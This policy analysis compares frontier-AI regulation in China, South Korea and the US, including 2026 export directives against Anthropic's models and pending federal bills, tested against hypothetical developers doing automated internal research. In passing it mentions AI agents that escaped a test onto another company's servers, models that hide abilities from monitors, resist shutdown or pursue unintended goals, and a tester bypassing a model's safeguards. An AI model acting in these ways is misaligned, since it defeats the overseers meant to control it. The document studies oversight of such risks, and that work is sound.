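
### Later Chinese measures

In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, one of the statutes regulators use to punish breaches of the Interim Measures. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the change as part of a move towards sector-specific rules. The new Article 20, in force since January 2026, promotes AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, according to Linklaters. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* explains that some legislators had also wanted the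 law to strengthen risk prevention. But Article 20 sets goals for the state and gives developers no specific duty to limit what they train.

The amendment also raised the maximum corporate fine to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, according to Lusheng Law Firm. That is far below the $200 million we assumed a month's delay would cost A. Suspending a popular service would hurt a company much more than the fine.

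China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, discusses one of the more extreme dangers, that of people losing control of AI. However, the framework is guidance and sets no penalty for companies that disregard it.

A general AI law might eventually go further. ComplianceHub, a website about regulatory compliance, reports that new AI legislation is on the State Council's agenda for 2026. But an AI law was also on the agenda in 2023 and 2024, and no law followed either time, so the 2026 listing is weak evidence that binding rules are close.

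### Informal state control

The Chinese state has more power over companies than these laws suggest. Officials can summon executives, and state bodies influence companies' access to loans, land and electricity. In November 2020, Chinese authorities halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The authorities could probably stop A's research without an AI statute.

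Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials have used informal pressure to influence frontier training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips then delayed its next model. If the report is right, the state slowed a frontier developer, but only as a side effect of trying to rely less on American chips.

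Evidence that officials have slowed training for safety reasons is much harder to find. They may have done so privately, since a private instruction leaves no public record. But the government's published policy favours faster development, and informal control works only if officials know about the research and want to intervene. A's public products would give them a reason to watch the company, while B could attract less attention unless officials learned of it through its chips or investors.

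Informal power is therefore a poor substitute for a rule. Officials could use it to stop a dangerous project overnight, but developers can't know in advance which projects they would stop, and outsiders, including other governments, can't check whether the state is using this power.

### South Korea's duties for powerful models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) translates its opening articles. Part of the Act covers "high-impact" AI in a list of areas that includes hiring, loans, health care and transport, but not AI research.

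Article 32 is about powerful models. The decree that implements it was written with a loss of control over highly advanced AI in mind, according to Digital Today. A system has to meet three conditions, which 김's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) sets out:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

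The duties don't depend on a developer's revenue, so they could cover B. But the second and third conditions require judgement, so a developer could dispute either, and both are hard to apply before the model exists.

The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Eichen, in an article for the privacy association IAPP, describes detailed but not legally binding guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT. The developer should update its risk assessment every quarter and assign it to people outside its development, business and marketing teams. After adding a safeguard, it has to repeat the assessment to check that the safeguard worked. It must send its documentation to the ministry within three months of determining that the model is covered, and report a serious safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it.

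On paper, South Korea's rules are stricter than California's SB 53, but as Eichen describes them, they set no level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

### Whether any model is covered

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the conditions. The computation threshold alone doesn't explain this, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, was well above it. The government must have doubted such estimates or thought that even the largest models didn't meet one of the other conditions.

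The government's January statement that no model was covered is now difficult to defend, because the wording of the decree probably covers at least one foreign model. In July 2026 President Lee Jae-myung told officials to prepare for losing access to Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, as 서 reports in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"* (2026). Mythos can reportedly find software vulnerabilities and plan intrusions as well as an expert. Such a model very likely meets the second and third conditions, and the LessWrong guess for Mythos 5 is far above the computation threshold. The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users in Korea.

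Korean developers are probably still below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in July that the government was giving each company in the national model programme 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that a Mythos-class model would take about 10,000. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second, 753 chips would take more than four years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 would take about four months.

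### Developing a model without providing it

A and B might both fall outside the Act because it defines a developer as a business that develops *and provides* AI. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) describes an example that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave at a seminar in November 2026. A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could say that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and that the Act therefore doesn't apply to it. Kang did not say this reading was correct, but wanted the government to rule it out.

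A could make the same argument about its large model during the nine months of research. The ministry might reply that if A sells other AI products, it already counts as a developer and has duties for every powerful model it builds. B has a better argument because it provides nothing to anyone. The question is unsettled in South Korea, but China's Article 2 is clear on it.

The Act also exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security, as specified by decree. A's commercial research would not qualify, but B's work might if it were solely for the Korean military.

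### Small fines and a grace period

The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won under Article 43, according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. The maximum fine was worth about $20,300 when the Act took effect, which A earns in 32 seconds. Our assumed one-month delay would cost A almost 10,000 times as much as that fine.

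The government has promised to suspend even this fine for at least a year, until January 2027, and may extend this grace period. Jie reports that there will be no investigations before it ends, but Digital Today reports that the ministry will still investigate extreme cases, such as fatal accidents. Eichen points out that the ministry can also still issue corrective orders. The duties already apply, but until the grace period ends a company can ignore them at almost no financial risk. Min had already criticized the draft decree in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

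Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, defended the Act as a starting point that had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". A light start is reasonable for the start-ups that worry about the Act, but those companies do not train models with 10^26 operations. The government could have postponed fines for small companies and applied them to frontier developers immediately.

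South Korea's government has also made its priorities fairly clear. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon argued in September that a country trying to catch up should not slow itself down (박, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*, 2026). The government plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure next year and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust (박, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, 2026).

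Korea's government also has informal power over any developer that relies on it for chips, because that developer would hesitate to defy the ministry, whatever the fine. But the minister who would have to order the developer to stop is also asking for enough chips to build a frontier model.

### Companies A and B in each country

The table treats both companies as if they were based in the country named.

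| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Train the large model and use it only for internal research | No duties for A or B under the Interim Measures | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports for A and B, unless "provides" excludes internal models |
| Sell A's small model to the public | Rules on content and training data, and usually a security assessment and filing | Notices and labels for users, but no Article 32 duties below 10^26 operations |
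| Formal power to stop the activity | Suspension of the public service | An order to stop or correct a violation |
| Maximum fine | About $1.4 million under the Cybersecurity Law | About $20,300, only after a company ignores an order |

Judged by the eight questions, China's Measures fail on the trigger, because the regulator's powers begin when a company offers a service to the public. Korea's Act comes closer to regulating A's internal research but fails on enforcement. Korea's legislators could fix much of this by raising the fine and clarifying that a company can be a developer without providing its model to anyone.

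Between late June and early August 2026, Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One bill, from Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Officials could use that power on A's or B's large model only if they knew about the model.

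## The US government's use of export controls in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government sent a letter singling out AI models it considered dangerous. It relied on export law because it had no AI statute to use. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn its two most powerful models worldwide. Korean legislators are still debating whether to give officials the power to single out a dangerous model.

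### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public, saying the model was too great a threat to cybersecurity (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine powerful new models before release.

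Summaries of the order differ on when this review happens. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* puts it up to 30 days before public release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which would usually happen before public release. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both the draft and the signed order ruled out a mandatory licence.

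On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow bypass exposing a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

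On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) dates Fable's return to the same day, 18 days after the letter, but other accounts date it to July 1.

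### What the directive prohibited

Anthropic described the directive as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, and some reports described it as an order to disable the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a narrower directive, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before sending either model abroad or making it available to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

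The legal definition of "foreign person" excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The directive therefore did not forbid an Indian engineer with a green card from using Mythos, but a Canadian on a temporary work visa would have needed a licence.

The directive therefore left most Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice. The directive also did not forbid Anthropic to train a successor or to let its American staff use Mythos for research. It restricted internal use by foreign employees until the June 26 letter exempted those employees for Mythos 5.

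### Whether access to a model is an export

US export law covers goods and also "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a chip company shows secret designs to a Chinese engineer in California, this can legally count as sending the designs to China.

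A model's weights fit this rule fairly well, but ordinary access fits it much less well, because the user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring some remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

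The government could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because foreign companies can distil a model by questioning it many times. *Harvard Law Review* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

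The choice of countries is also hard to defend. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick, in his letter, gave misuse by such services as the reason for the licence requirement. But the requirement also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the danger had a factual basis but finds no precedent for a requirement this broad.

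### Directives to one company and ways to challenge them

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. This was the first such letter to cover every foreigner. The department had often used earlier ones to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

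A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. The company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive exceeded the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Commerce ended the directive a week later. An official can therefore withdraw a powerful product for weeks on a disputed reading of the law and restore it before a court rules on that reading.

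### De facto licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. No law required OpenAI to get approval for GPT-5.6, but the government had just forced a rival's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

The description fits the release of AI models better than their development. Companies needed the government's goodwill to sell their strongest models, but no one has shown that they needed it to train them.

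Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner lists basic questions that were still unanswered in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government keep the tests classified but publish a computation or capability threshold, so that developers would at least know whether it was reviewing them.

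The review may also go further than the published order. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. It also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name them. If any of these decisions stopped internal use as well as release, the government has more control over development than the June episode suggests.

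### Evaluation agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI have had voluntary testing agreements since 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and other developers joined in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. The center's staff test models and can tell a company about dangers they find.

The first two agreements gave the government access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. They were also written for models that will be released. A developer has no legal duty to act on the findings, though after June it might worry about how another part of the same department would respond.

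### Speed, flexibility and favouritism

The best argument for the directive is that it worked quickly. If a model can help criminals or foreign spies attack computer networks, waiting for legislation is a poor option. An official can also adjust a directive as the facts change. Lutnick did this when he let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the executive order has longer-term value, because the government benchmark it creates could later support mandatory rules.

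Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for a power to block dangerous models. He wanted the power to rest on outside assessments and to include protection against political favouritism. The directive had no published standard and relied on facts the two sides disputed.

The administration's earlier treatment of Anthropic adds to the suspicion of favouritism. Earlier in 2026, it had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. A judge found that label illegal in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department's designation of Anthropic*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim". Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government did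 not plan similar controls on comparable models from other companies.

The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials weren't simply punishing Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes them as a sign of an industry-wide policy. OpenAI had shown its model to the government first, whereas Sacks accused Anthropic of refusing a request, so officials may have treated Anthropic more harshly because of that refusal. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a company is being penalized for recklessness or disloyalty. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that a president who controls model releases could use that power to extract concessions on speech.

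Strict export controls also have a commercial cost. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that they push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. A customer who has lost access to a model overnight has reason to keep a Chinese alternative ready. Several members of Congress want a statute authorizing federal review, which could answer some of the legal objections.

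### The request to pause cryptography research

The government's clearest intervention in research itself came later in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

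The administration then asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The December 5 joint statement does not mention a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings, tightened security and begun adding safeguards to commercial and internal models. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

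Reuters also reports that the NSA is considering stricter rules, under which researchers doing sensitive work might need security clearances and the agency might see significant results first. It is unclear whether these would be legal requirements. The US government tried to control advanced encryption software in the 1990s and failed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap is the same in cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

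The NSA apparently stopped research on unreleased models at three leading companies, which suggests that governments can act before a company has a product. But it asked them to stop work on only one subject, so they could move the freed computing power to other work, including designing more capable models.

### The directive, the request and the eight questions

| Question | June 12 directive | Cryptography request |
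|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sending the model abroad or giving a foreign person access | Research on one subject, before release |
| Coverage | Two models from one company, but Commerce could write to others | Three companies, reportedly |
| Substance | No foreign access without a licence | A pause in the work |
| Exemptions | US citizens and permanent residents, and later some trusted partners | Not public |
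| Definitions | Commerce interprets the export rules | The NSA decides what is sensitive |
| Visibility | A tip, reportedly from another company | The companies' own reports |
| Enforcement | Immediate, with criminal penalties under export law | No known penalty |
| Durability | Officials ended it after 18 days | Officials could drop it or make it a formal rule |

The directive had stronger enforcement than any law discussed so far. Losing its main product for 18 days hurts a company far more than a $1 million fine, and a wilful breach of US export law is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. But the directive failed on its trigger, because an American company can train and use a model at home without exporting anything.

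If Commerce sent Company A such a letter in the first month of its internal research, A would have to lock its foreign researchers out of the large model unless they got licences. Its other staff and the AI agents they supervised could carry on. The more of its research A had automated, the less the letter would slow it down.

Commerce would also need to know that the model existed. In June the warning came from somebody who had tested a model already in use, but no outsider could test A's. Because A has no plan to release the large model, the voluntary 30-day review would never begin, and the evaluation agreements might not cover the model either. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged the NSA to include internal models that companies never intend to release. The framework is still secret, so the public can't tell whether the agency took that advice.

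If officials did learn of the large model, they could put pressure on A by threatening to halt sales of its small one. At $20 billion a year, 18 days without sales would cost A about $986 million, almost five times what we assumed it would lose from a month's delay in research. A might well agree to pause its automated research, even though no law required it to.

Company B has no sales to lose. A directive could bar its foreign researchers from using the model, and its managers would risk prosecution if they ignored the directive. If B employed only US citizens and permanent residents and kept the model in the United States, it could comply without changing anything.

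## Federal bills on oversight and pre-emption of state law

Export law places few limits on Company B, but a statute written for AI could apply to it directly. Members of Congress have proposed several such bills since September 2025, though none had become law by early December 2026. Some would also stop states from enforcing their own frontier AI laws, so passing one could leave developers with fewer legal duties than they have now.

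### A broad duty and a narrow ban

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Once a developer takes steps to start a training run, it would have to take part, whatever its revenue, and hand over code, training data or model weights when the department asks. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million a day. Over A's nine months, the penalties would exceed what A would lose from our assumed one-month delay.

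The bill's ban is much narrower. It forbids anyone to "deploy" a system without meeting these duties, and it defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to the system "outside the custody of the developer". A's staff and agents work inside A's custody, so the ban would never apply to their research, or to anything B does. The ban also requires only that the developer take part in the tests, whatever the results. If the department found that A's model hid its abilities from its overseers, it would send A a report and could recommend ways to contain the model, but A could still use and sell it.

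The bill might not apply to B at all. It covers systems built "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and B could argue that a model it never offers to anyone is not for use in commerce.

The bill might matter more for the recommendations that would follow the tests. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, based partly on what the tests showed about automated AI development. It would also have to propose ways of managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* takes this as a sign that the bill's drafters are serious about the danger. The bill would not pre-empt state laws. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

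### How a new law can reduce constraint

If a federal law leaves state laws in place, a developer has to obey both, so the federal law can only add to its duties. If the federal law pre-empts state laws, the developer has only the federal duties in the area it pre-empts. For example, suppose a state requires a company to report an accident within three days, and Congress then replaces that rule with a federal one that allows 15 days. The company now has a federal duty to report, but it can wait 12 days longer than before.

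Congress has already rejected stand-alone pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That December, President Trump signed the executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Senator Maria Cantwell, who had led the fight against the moratorium, objected that the order threatened states "with lawsuits and funding cuts" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, 2025).

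An executive order can't repeal a state law. To defeat SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, for instance by burdening interstate commerce. The first argument is difficult while there is no federal statute on frontier AI. The prospect of a lawsuit may discourage other states from legislating, but SB 53 was still in force a year after the order.

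### What the June draft would add and remove

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its rules for frontier models use the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. It would also establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and give it $100 million, though the center's standards would be voluntary, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

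A draft federal bill would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model. They would therefore lose authority over A's nine months of research but keep it over the sale of A's small model, which worries people much less.

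The Future of Privacy Forum expects the bar to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 most. Readers can use its comparison of the draft with those three laws to check, duty by duty, whether the draft would tighten or loosen constraints.

| Duty | Strongest state rule | June draft | Effect on constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of large developers | Every year from 2028, for compliance only (Illinois) | Every six months, for compliance and adequacy | Rises |
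| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 15 days | Falls |
| Incidents that count | Mostly those that have hurt someone, plus some deception by a model | No injury needed, but deception left out | Mixed |
| Registration | Required (New York, Illinois) | None | Falls |
| Developers with revenue of $50 million or less | Must report incidents | No duties as frontier developers | Falls |
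| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (New York, Illinois) | $1 million per violation per day | Rises for lasting breaches |

The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft's penalties may be weaker than the states', because the draft caps penalties for a continuing violation at $1 million a day and the state laws don't clearly do so. That seems to overestimate the state penalties, since a court may well treat a continuing breach as a single violation. If A went nine months without a framework, it could owe about $270 million under the draft, compared with perhaps $1 million under SB 53.

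Overall, the draft would probably constrain A more than the state laws do, because a licensed auditor would judge twice a year whether A's safeguards were good enough. It would constrain B less, because B would lose even its duty under California law to report incidents.

The bar would also stop states from making improvements to their laws, such as those OpenAI has asked California to make. If Congress passed the draft at the start of 2027, Illinois couldn't require its first audit until 2030. Three years is long enough to repeat A's nine-month project four times. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's own transparency and audit duties would also lapse after three years, so Congress would have to act again to keep them.

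The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought its pre-emption clause made it a net negative as written. The comparison supports that conclusion for developers like B. For A, whether the draft is a net negative depends on how much the states would have improved their laws in those three years.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier rules as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Clearing committee would not guarantee a floor vote. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

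The bill sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest covers any company that has started training a frontier model. The middle tier covers companies that, over the past three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier raises those thresholds to $5 billion in earnings and $10 billion in spending. A has enough revenue for the top tier, and we can assume it has spent the $10 billion. B can afford the spending for the middle tier but has no revenue, so it stays in the lowest tier.

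A developer would have to publish a framework that met the Commerce Department's minimum requirements, and hire an auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. It would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, including for internal use, and report to the department at least every six months.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This sets a standard for whether safeguards are sufficient, which no enacted state law does, but A could meet it fairly easily by predicting that automated research will cure diseases. If the verifier still recommended changes, A would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The bill doesn't require A to carry out the recommendations, though the department could write rules that do.

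The strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's "development, deployment, or internal use" on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't get around it by distilling the model.

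If an order stopped A's research for 45 days, A would lose about $300 million at our assumed rate. Defying the order for that long could cost A $450 million in fines, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This power would be less arbitrary than the directive the department sent Anthropic in June. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and notify Congress of any order within three days. No other part of the government, including the President, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But except for constitutional claims, a court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a company might lose 45 days of work without ever getting a court hearing.

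The bill would also improve incident reporting by requiring every frontier developer, including B, to report a theft of weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. The department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them to account for more efficient algorithms.

### A possible gap between state and federal duties

The FRONTIER Act's bar on state laws has no expiry date, but it covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosure of catastrophic risk. This wording would apparently still allow a state to ban unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done. General laws would also remain in force, including those California is using to sue OpenAI.

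The word "new" makes it unclear whether the bar covers SB 53, whose duties already exist. The bill's sponsors want to prevent a patchwork of state rules, so they presumably mean to include SB 53. If so, the bar would displace it as soon as the bill became law, while A would have a year to publish its federal framework. Unless an emergency order stopped the research, A could complete all nine months of it within that year without having to follow a framework under either law.

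In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, Khan (2026) warns of the same kind of gap. Congress could close it by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty replaces it.

### Companies A and B under the two fullest bills

| | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | FRONTIER Act, once its duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | A, and probably B, must join the testing programme | A registers and publishes a framework; B has no routine duties |
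| Internal research | A and B hand over code, data and weights on request, and may carry on | A sends summaries every three months and its verifier reports every six; B reports incidents |
| Power to stop the research | None | Emergency order against A or B |
| Sale of A's small model | No duties | No duties, unless an emergency order covers it |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

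The emergency power is the only provision in either bill that could halt B's research, but the Secretary would first have to know about it. B wouldn't register, publish a framework or hire a verifier. The department would depend on B to report its own incidents, or on a confidential tip from the public. If the Department of Energy had heard of B, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill could put B's weights in a government laboratory, but officials couldn't order B to act on the results.

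### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on July 23, 2026. The bill would require companies to be able to restrict or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to do so. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, and officials could inspect its premises to check that it had complied.

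Lieu describes this as a power over a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that one of these incidents has already occurred:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in damage;
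- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last two could cover early warning signs, so the Secretary wouldn't always have to wait for a disaster. But incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. OpenAI could have argued that this excluded the attack on Hugging Face because it began in a test, although the test was plainly no longer controlled by the time the agents reached another company's servers.

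It is unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. It applies to a company that makes a system available to third parties, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computation to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A's large model meets the computation threshold, but A doesn't sell it. If A also sells another model that meets all these tests, officials might argue that they could shut down any of A's expensive systems. A would reply that the bill applies only to the one it sells. B sells nothing, so it would be exempt unless the Department of Homeland Security used its power to change the definitions.

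### Measurement without restriction

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track how well AI systems can do AI research. Any new agreement for the government to test a developer's model before release would have to include a test of this ability. The developer would also have to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model and how much of that work no human had reviewed. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180, with no progress beyond its introduction.

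Such figures would be useful because Claude graded its own share of Anthropic's research. But the bill does not restrict automated research, and developers would not have to sign an agreement. A and B would have no reason to offer an internal model for a pre-release test. If a company refused to sign because it disliked the disclosure terms, the government would also lose the test.

### One national standard or several state laws

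In the Senate, much depends on Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, who had published a framework for frontier AI by early October. Earlier in the year she said she was "committed" to a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). Her main demand, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, is that federal agencies and national laboratories lead the testing of frontier models. This would rely less on private auditors than Obernolte and Trahan's bills do. It would constrain A's research only if officials tested the model before A's staff used it and could act on the results. On state law, Cantwell has opposed the moratorium and what she called the December order's "overly broad preemption", but her position is compatible with accepting narrower pre-emption.

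*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any federal law must pre-empt state rules because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The FRONTIER Act's supporters agree. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork", and Trahan wants developers to have one clear standard.

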